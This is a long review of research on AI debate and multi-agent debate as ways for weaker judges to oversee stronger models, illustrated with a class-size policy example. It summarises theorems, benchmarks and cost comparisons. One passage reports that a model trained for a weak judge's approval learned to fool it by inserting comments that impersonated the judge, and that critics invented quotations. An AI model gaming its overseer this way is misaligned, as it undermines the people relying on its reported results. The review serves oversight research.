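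*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule. The opponent wins if it objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors and can show this. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with some weighting, and the debate continues there. If a prover says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim when most do not, a random pick from the papers it counted as supportive exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If it says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so the opponent objects and wins.

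With three layers of arguments like the two-thirds one, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs catch it 95 percent of the time. If each layer has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take nearly a million checks. This guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

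A policy tournament could use the sensitivity objection without the mathematics. The attacker would get credit for showing that the case for smaller classes fails if one uncertain figure, such as the number of teachers the colleges can train, is slightly wrong. Showing that weakness probably shouldn't defeat the motion automatically, because some good policies depend on a single fact, and the legislator may be able to check it.

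### Where policy questions break the assumptions

These results all assume that a dispute ends in something the judge can settle. Budget disputes often do, because the judge can check the accounts. But the class-size debate may come down to whether a modest gain in reading for six-year-olds is worth more than higher pay for the teachers of older children, which accounts can't settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers count as correct by definition. Two legislators who weigh these differently would be different oracles, so perfect debaters could prove the policy right to one and wrong to the other without either result being a mistake.

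Forecasts cause a different problem. Irving and colleagues point out that repeatedly splitting a long process in half works only if the process doesn't involve chance. Suppose the defender predicts six years of teacher recruitment and assumes that each year falls in the best quarter of the likely range. No single year looks false, so the attacker can't point to one as the error. If the years are independent, though, the chance of six such years in a row is 1 in 4,096. An AI attacker should be free to object to the pattern, as a human would, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of objection.

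Combining evidence is also difficult. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations can be added together, as costs can, but are unsure whether it works otherwise. Most policy considerations don't seem to combine this way. For example, a teacher shortage can determine whether small classes have any benefit, as well as how large the benefit is.

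The judge can also make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may reject a true premise that both debaters accept because she doesn't believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person gets the check wrong, and the user must supply both rates. An organiser could perhaps estimate them for checks of arithmetic or quotations. For a claim like "experienced teachers will stay", she would have to wait years to find out whether it was true.

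Judging errors can do even more damage when models learn from debates. Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems a learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *k* times *d* if the judge is wrong *k* times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposed debaters are wrong half the time in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, so an adversarial format is not always best, even in theory. These theorems concern training, though, and a policy tournament would normally use models that are already trained.

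### When models revise towards each other

Multi-agent debate has no opponents, so it needs a separate theory, about whether revision moves the group towards the truth.

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) assumes that a model first forms an idea of what a question is about and then answers according to that idea. Other models' answers change which idea seems most likely. Suppose a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the central problem with the class-size plan is teacher supply rather than cost. It then reads five answers about cost, each twice as likely to come from a model that considers cost central than from one that considers teacher supply central. The odds shift towards cost by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so the model now favours cost by 8 to 1. The calculation counts the five answers as five separate pieces of evidence, even if they all came from copies of one model that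 share a tendency to focus on cost.

From this setup, Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round changes their leading idea falls to zero. If enough answers are similar, they outweigh the other answers and the question itself. The more models share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would help, because different models learn from much the same data, but this argument is plausible rather than proven. The proofs about copies and similar answers describe very large groups, but in experiments with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are weak by current standards, a model was more likely to give an answer when more of the others had given it.

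One proposed remedy is to carry only the answers that differ most from each other into each new round. In a policy review, this could keep an unusual objection from being lost among the majority's answers.

### Why average belief stays where it started

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, conclude that debate does not, on average, raise belief in the right answer. In their model, this belief is a martingale, a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where she may win or lose the next bet but on average neither gains nor loses.

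Imagine that three identical models each have an urn with three white balls, for the right answer, and two black balls, for the wrong one. A model's belief in the right answer is the share of white balls in its urn, which starts at 0.6. Each model answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for each of the three answers, including its own, so its urn now holds eight.

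| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.6. Belief rises in about 65 percent of cases, but the falls are larger than the rises, so the two cancel exactly. The average would stay at 0.6 however many more rounds follow.

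A majority vote is more likely to be right than a single model. At least two of the three models are right with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, even before they read each other's answers. That probability approaches 1 as more models are added. Voting helps only because each model is more likely to be right than wrong. If the urns had started with two white balls and three black, the vote would have been right 35 percent of the time. The martingale result is therefore compatible with experiments in which a debating group outperforms a single model, since such debates usually end with a vote.

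Choi and colleagues' proof assumes that each model's belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes, but a weak model reading strong ones does not. A more serious limitation is that the urn counts answers and ignores reasons. A model that reads a careful explanation of why the colleges cannot train enough teachers adds one ball, just as if it had read a bare "no". If good reasons persuade models more than bad ones do, belief in the correct answer should drift upwards.

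Later work relies on that possibility. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer tends to rise if models attach confidence scores to their answers and the scores track correctness. In the urn example, counting each right answer twice would lift the average belief from 0.60 to about 0.66 in one round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by training models to criticise the responses they read instead of just counting them. Both methods need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Policy questions, unlike maths problems, offer few chances to train such a signal.

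Even an upward drift would do little to correct omissions. The urn contains a fixed set of colours, each representing an answer, and revision cannot add a new one. If none of the models' answers includes the loss of experienced teachers from poor schools, further rounds of revision will not add it.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Debaters with assigned sides don't have to agree, so an unusual objection is more likely to survive, provided one of them thinks of it.

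Suppose five critics review the class-size memo and each has a 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw. If their results are independent, all five miss a flaw with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Now suppose that 30 percent of the flaws are invisible to every critic, but each critic still finds half of all flaws. Out of 100 flaws, each critic finds 50 of the 70 visible ones. The chance that all five miss a visible flaw is (20/70)⁵, or about 0.002, so nearly all the flaws that all five miss are among the invisible 30 percent.

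| Number of critics | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30 percent of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

The top row is the same in both columns, so testing one critic at a time can't show which column applies. The organiser needs to test two critics on the same planted flaws. If both miss the same 36 percent of flaws, rather than the 25 percent expected if their errors were independent, some flaws are hard for both or the critics share a blind spot. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separated these two causes in tests of language models and found that most shared errors came from items that were hard for all the models. Mixing models removed only the other shared errors.

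In the right-hand column, adding a sixth critic of the same kind would catch almost no more flaws, and neither would adding another hundred. A critic that finds a third of the invisible flaws would cut the share missed from 30 percent to 20, even if it were worse than the others at everything else. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for models that answer questions. If every pair of models has equally correlated errors, the group's error rate levels off above zero however many models join, even if their answers are combined in the best possible way.

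How an organiser combines the critics' work also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 percent of questions about Colombian law, though lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions must account for some of that. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, fewer than the best single model. A policy review should therefore keep objections that only one critic raises, and someone then has to work out which of them are sound.

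The 30 percent can also change during a debate. A critic that overlooks the teacher shortage when asked for general comments may find it at once if the defender claims that hiring will be easy. This is a good reason to prefer a debate to separate reviews, but the urn model and the blind-spot calculation omit it, so they can't be used to estimate how many hidden flaws an opponent's reply would expose.

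## Experiments with known answers: does an opponent help the judge?

Researchers can use questions whose answers they know to compare how often a judge is right after a debate, after hearing one adviser, and with no help.

### When the debaters know more than the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

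| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy was rather easy to beat here, because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues also limit their claim to debates in which evidence is checked. Without that check, a debater could invent plot details to support its answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including maths and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a judge that read the article did better still. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

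Both situations arise in a policy review. If the debaters have searched through hiring records that the legislator hasn't read, an opponent can produce a record that a single adviser left out. But the 2024 results give little reason to expect an opponent to help much when the flaw is in the reasoning of a memo she already has.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case, in which the judge can see everything. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem and argues for its answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After further speeches, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge hears only the model that wrote the answer. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2024 because that model never has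 to defend an answer somebody else chose.

The programming problems were 976 competition tasks with hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and use it to produce a new grid without errors.

Most of the answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. F1 combines the two:

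F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 75 percent accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. If it rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers, along with 5 correct ones, its accuracy rises to 85 percent and its macro-F1 to 0.78. A gain of 14 points in macro-F1 therefore doesn't mean 14 more correct verdicts in every hundred.

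| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge's error rate, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 30.3% to 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 19.2% to 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5% to 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% to 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% to 22.4% |

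For the last two pairs, the experiment rules out a large benefit but could have missed a benefit of three to five points. In the other three, the judges mostly stopped approving wrong answers. The share of all answers that they wrongly approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and wrongful rejections hardly changed. A legislator would most want to avoid wrongful approvals, since a wrongly approved memo can become law.

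The critic did more than give the judge extra text to read. When Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second adviser that defended its own separate answer, the larger judge did not detectably improve and the smaller one got worse.

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and build its own test of the program. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score by about 8 points and the debate score by about 1, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The original instructions seem to have led some judges to report bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it for an error that the preceding line of code prevented.

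### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's objection instead of summarising it.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge had little to gain from the critic, which was about as good at classifying answers as the judge was alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. A simpler explanation, that models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, doesn't account for these failures, because that was true of every debater in the study, including those in these two pairs.

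Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a copy of the debater. With this better judge, the debate score stayed at about 0.84, but the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, which cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3.

To see whether judges checked objections, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancy and 31 percent in debate. The small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent. In the three successful pairs, the rate was at least 88 percent in both formats. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain a fall from 82 to 31 percent.

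In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also checked less, so the five pairs can't show what happens when a strong critic is paired with a careless judge.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their forum summary of the paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give the same gains, rounded to 16, 14 and 14 points. They also write that debate helped judges above a "capabilities threshold", but in the paper they conclude that a judge's raw ability does not predict whether it benefits. One result partly supports the threshold idea, because the only judge that benefited on code was also the best programmer of the three. But a threshold can't fully explain the results, since a still better judge benefited less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also got mixed results from weaker AI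 judges, although debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

An organiser can test for both conditions before paying for a tournament. She could prepare several versions of the class-size memo, plant flaws in half of them, and ask the critic and the judge separately which versions are sound. If the critic does no better than the judge, debate probably won't help much. If the critic does better, she can run a few short debates and read the judge's explanations to see whether it checked the memo again.

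### A bound worth checking and a bug the judge missed

One of the programming tasks shows how a useful objection works. In programming, a tree is a set of nodes that branch out from a root, and a node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. Given a number of nodes, *n*, and a total, *s*, the program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*, or print "No" if that was impossible.

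The smallest total of subtree sizes comes from a star, in which all the other nodes are children of the root. The root's subtree has *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one, so the total is *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1. The submitted program set the lower limit at *n*, which is too low. With three nodes, the only possible shapes are a star, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and a chain, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The program accepted a total of 3, which is impossible.

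Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum was 2*n* − 1. The judge derived the bound itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program. According to the paper, neither debater had run that test, but the forum summary credits the critic with a concrete failing case. In its written assessment before the speeches, the critic had also wrongly accepted a total of 2 for two nodes, where the minimum is 3.

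Some objections to a policy have the same form. Cutting class sizes from 30 pupils to 20 requires 50% more classes, so a memo that budgets for only a third more class teachers must be wrong. The legislator can check that without knowing anything else about schools.

The gpt-oss pair provides the opposite case. A program set a number *m* to 1, doubled it while it was smaller than the input *n*, and printed 4*m*. If *n* is 0, the doubling never starts and the program prints 4, but the correct answer is 1. The critic identified this input and gave the correct answer. The judge then drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with 99 percent confidence.

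The critic made a mistake too when it said the program would print 0 rather than 4, and the forum summary leaves this out. A judge that ran through the few lines of code would have found both that mistake and the real bug.

### How much later speeches add

Elasky and colleagues also gave judges only the answer and the critic's opening. In the three successful pairs, these verdicts matched those from the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time, and the difference in macro-F1 was not statistically significant. Rebuttals changed more of the small Qwen judge's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge's error rate fell by only 0.2 points.

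Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that the number of turns made little difference. Neither result comes from policy debates, but both are evidence against long tournaments if the aim is a verdict. For the two Claude models, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and the opening alone cost $0.76. An organiser planning ten turns per debate, as in Mazur's benchmark, might do better to spend the money on opening critiques from several models.

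Later turns could still help find faults, since these experiments counted changed verdicts, not new objections. For example, the capacity of the training colleges came up only after the defender had answered the attacker's opening.

Elasky and colleagues reply that rebuttals may matter more in training, because a model learns from many debates, and longer ones could give it more varied material. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested rebuttals while training a model on maths problems. They rewarded the model whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, partly by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its real accuracy fell. Accuracy did not fall when they added a critic. Adding a rebuttal did not help further with the normal judge, but it did when they prevented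 the judge from reasoning at length.

So the reply is partly right, at least for weak judges. But the speeches were not encouraging. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations, and the solver's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote at length and won almost every time.

### When checking or competition makes judges worse

In one small experiment, giving the judge a fact-checker made the results worse, though it might seem an obvious remedy for a judge's failure to check claims. A researcher used Claude to invent three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read descriptions of the continents and debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions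 of another model that had access to them.

| Questions allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Asking a checker two questions made each judge 7.5 points worse. The larger judge did worse mostly because the answers were misleading. For instance, it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the government paid but did not mention a dispute, and the checker answered "no", which made an honest debater look dishonest. The smaller judge more often checked a claim that was true but irrelevant and then trusted the debater who had made it.

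The false "no" is partly a fault of this particular checker, and with 20 questions the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. Confirming a true but irrelevant claim is a more general risk. A defender of smaller classes could say that every teacher in Project STAR held a state certificate. The legislator's staff would confirm it, and she might then trust the defender's claim that the state can find enough certified teachers, even though that doesn't follow. Staff with time for only two checks should choose the claims on which the decision depends.

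Competition can also make error detection worse, as Chen, Niu and colleagues found in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025). They tested models on detecting whether another model's response contained a mistake, and scored them by F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching every error. They compared three formats, in which models argued assigned sides before a judge, revised towards agreement, or cooperated by adding missing evidence and conceding good points. GPT-4o mini was both a debater and the judge in these examples.

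| Models | Better model alone | Opponents | Agreement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

The opponents misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims, and their results got worse with more rounds. Models seeking agreement sometimes dropped a correct objection, especially when a strong model deferred to a weaker one. The cooperative format had one unfair advantage because it skipped the debate whenever both models agreed at the start, but the opponents still did worse when given the same rule.

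Chen and colleagues trace the problem to incentives. If both debaters will say whatever wins, one stable outcome is that their speeches carry no information and a sensible judge ignores them, so competition alone can't guarantee any improvement. A judge that listens anyway may end up worse off than if it had heard nothing. Khan and colleagues' results show that debaters don't always behave this way, especially when the judge can rely on checked quotations.

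The results probably differ from those of Elasky and colleagues for two reasons. First, Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer, while Chen and colleagues' opponents had to disagree regardless. Second, GPT-4o mini was both judge and debater, so neither opponent was better than the judge at finding errors on its own. A policy tournament assigns sides, so in that respect it is closer to Chen and colleagues' format, which failed.

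*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a cooperative format did 6.3 percent better than debate when the judge was the weakest one tested, but about 3 percent worse with two stronger judges.

### What an answer key leaves out

An answer key can show whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether anyone found the right fault. In trial debates on maths, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept a solution with the correct final number, even though nobody had established its central step. Scored against the key, that is a success, and finding further flaws earns no credit once the judge has rejected an answer.

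Objections to a policy are also harder to test. Critics objected to correct answers in under 2 percent of the logic debates but in 3 to 11 percent of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does sounds plausible to a judge that isn't running it. A false forecast that experienced teachers will leave could sound just as plausible, and the legislator can't run a program to check it. Kenton and colleagues similarly warn about their training results that, without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

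Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This makes the scores meaningful, but it excludes disputes about what a question means, which is where policy framing usually goes wrong.

Such disputes remained in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. In earlier experiments with it, Elasky and colleagues found that after a debate, judges approved 90 percent of the programs that had failed the official tests, compared with 30 percent when they saw the program alone. Much of this was due to flaws in the tasks and their tests. For example, one task asked for a series of dates with both ends included. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten dates, and the judge approved them. The official test required nine, so the judge's approval counted as an error.

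AI reviewers then read the debates alongside the tasks and tests. They found problems in 57 percent of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Elasky and colleagues can't say how many of these problems the reviewers would have found without the debates. They rewrote the faulty tasks, which makes sense for testing a judge. In a policy review, though, a motion with two reasonable readings is a fault to report, and scoring against an answer key based on only one reading could count that discovery as an error.

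## Debate compared with voting and with one model at equal cost

A debate uses more computation than a single answer, so some of its benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the argument. In the invented comparison for the class-size memo, one debate used as much computation as thirteen critics. A fair test has to give the alternative the same amount of computation as the debate.

The same amount of compute can be used in several other ways, and each tests a different explanation for the debate's benefit. If a majority vote over repeated answers from one model does as well as the debate, the model needed more attempts, not an opponent. If one call to a larger model does as well, the debate was making up for the smaller models' lack of ability. If independent answers from several different models do as well, the variety helped, and the models didn't need to read each other's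 work.

Researchers tested five versions of multi-agent debate on nine benchmarks with four models. Debate did not reliably beat a single model that reasoned step by step or voted over its own answers, even when debate used more computation. Debate improved when the researchers mixed different models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also notes that plain debate often scores below a majority vote while using more computation.

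### Five readings or a hearing

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared repetition, larger models and a debate-like procedure on the same evidence, using 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, the models received the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and they could not search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

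In the debate-like procedure, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger quote passages for or against the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to help. A finding counts only if the auditor reads it the same way as the model that proposed it. A fixed rule turns the findings that count into a verdict, and if none count, the Tribunal abstains.

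The table gives the main results. "9B" means a model has 9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, a rough measure of its size. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Claims decided | Decisions that were correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
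| Majority vote of five 9B readings | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled by the Tribunal where it decided | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

Five other versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right. The low scores come mostly from abstention. The 9B Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge got 63 of those right. An abstention counted as "not enough information", which was the correct verdict for only 45 of the 300 claims. The Tribunal also got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, because it almost never accepted findings on both sides.

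Some abstentions were avoidable. One claim put tourism at 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, but the packet gave three figures between 8 and 11 percent. Three of the single judges, from two model families, refuted the claim. However, all six versions of the Tribunal abstained because one of its rules barred numerical comparisons over a period that the claim did not mention. A policy tournament with strict rules of evidence could exclude a sound objection in the same way.

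The Tribunal was slightly more accurate than the judge on the 166 claims it decided, getting 130 right to the judge's 121. Letting it overrule the judge on those claims corrected 16 errors and introduced 7, which raised the total number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. The judge's verdict stood on the other claims, so the Tribunal's abstentions did not lower the total.

This is a use for a debate that often fails to reach a verdict, but the vote of five did just as well with slightly fewer tokens. Both methods gained about 3 points, and the uncertainty range for the Tribunal's gain starts at zero. Shuffling the evidence alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8 percent of claims. The Tribunal helped the 27B judge more, by up to 10 points, but that only brought it level with the 9B judge working alone. Using an auditor from another developer did not reduce the errors it shared with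 the judge.

The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge because it declined to decide more often. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while the 27B judge answered that there was not enough information, which counted as an error. A legislator might prefer the stricter reading when reviewing a policy memo. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the instructions with the 9B model and switched off extended reasoning, so the result is not good evidence against larger models in general.

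The Tribunal does leave a record of the quotations behind each verdict, which a vote does not, but someone has to read that record to catch mistakes. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, the 9B Tribunal still decided 38 claims. It refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, but it was about a different news story.

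Other comparisons at equal compute show at best a small advantage for debate. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate scored 1.3 points above a vote over one model's repeated answers, but Pavlíček and colleagues note that this difference is within its uncertainty. Mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several answers without any argument, scored 2.7 points above the vote. Model size mattered more in that experiment, since no arrangement of an 8B model matched a single call to the 70B model of the same family. Pavlíček and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela on questions that require combining several facts. With an equal cap on reasoning tokens, a single call either did best or roughly matched the best of five multi-agent designs. Those designs caught up only when the text the models had to read was heavily corrupted.

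### How discussion loses right answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether reading other answers helps a model more than trying again. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. Before revising, the copies read each other's answers in one condition, each saw only its own in another, and they read answers to unrelated problems in a third. A vote decided the final answer in every condition. The questions were maths problems with large, awkward numbers and knowledge questions on subjects such as physics and accounting.

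| Model and task | One copy, one answer | Revising alone | Reading unrelated answers | Reading each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
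| Ministral 3 8B, knowledge | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The first row shows that comparing debate only with a single answer can overstate its benefit. Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on maths, but copies that never read each other's answers did slightly better, and so did copies that read about the wrong problem.

The differences between Llama's results when debating and when revising alone could be due to chance. Ministral's sharp drop on maths may be partly due to a limit of 350 tokens per answer, because reading other answers made its own longer and some reached the limit before they were finished.

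Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. On maths, the copies of Qwen wrote almost the same amount in both conditions but read five times as much when they debated. Companies usually charge less for tokens that a model reads, so the difference in price is smaller. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, Qwen's debate costs about 1.9 times as much as revising alone, not 3.4 times, but it still scored lower.

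The copies lost right answers mainly by following the majority. On knowledge questions, Qwen copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5 percent of the time. They abandoned right answers 12.9 percent of the time and corrected wrong ones 18.9 percent of the time. At those rates, a group that starts with 60 right answers in 100 loses about 8 and gains about 8, which is roughly what the martingale result predicts for identical copies.

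Some right answers disappeared from the group during debate. When copies of Qwen worked alone on maths problems, at least one copy had the right answer to 70.3 percent of the problems after the last round, compared with 64.5 percent when the copies debated. Even a perfect judge choosing among the final answers could not have recovered the difference. In a policy review, staff should therefore save each model's objections before it reads any other model's.

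Confident peers also had too much influence. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each copy the other answers in order of stated confidence, highest first, and the copies tended to favour the first one, though they may have been responding to its position rather than the confidence. On maths, the Qwen copies reported an average confidence of 98 percent but were right 56 percent of the time. They were only 2.4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Showing each copy two answers instead of nine hardly reduced conformity on maths.

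All of these models are small and old by current standards, and stronger models resist a wrong majority better. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models, usually three, on puzzles in which every player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The teams discussed the players one at a time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, 3.6 percent. Models that began in a right majority kept their answer more than 97 percent of the time. Teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so had the strongest association with a better final score.

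Debate looks much better than voting in this study. The share of four-player puzzles solved completely rose from 17 percent in the initial majority vote to 69 percent after debate, and the share of eight-player puzzles rose from 3 to 36 percent. But the initial vote was an odd baseline, since a single model was right 35 percent of the time on average on the four-player puzzles. The models also got several more attempts as they worked through the players, and GPT-5, a stronger model, broke ties in the final vote. The tie-breaker can't explain the whole gain, because the individual models also improved, from 35 to 77 percent on the four-player puzzles. Without a control that gives each model the same number of attempts alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from argument.

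*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that accuracy could fall during debate even when strong models outnumbered weak ones, because models often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

### Separating votes, variety and argument

The most favourable result for debate comes from mixing models and letting them argue only when they disagree. *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The single model was GPT-4o mini, and the mixed group added DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus.

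| Method | Competition maths | School maths | Knowledge | Harder knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 61.5% |
| Vote over five answers from one model | 50.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Debate between copies of one model | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
| Mixed models vote | 50.5% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Mixed models always debate | 63.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
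| Mixture-of-agents, no debate | 60.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 79.0% |
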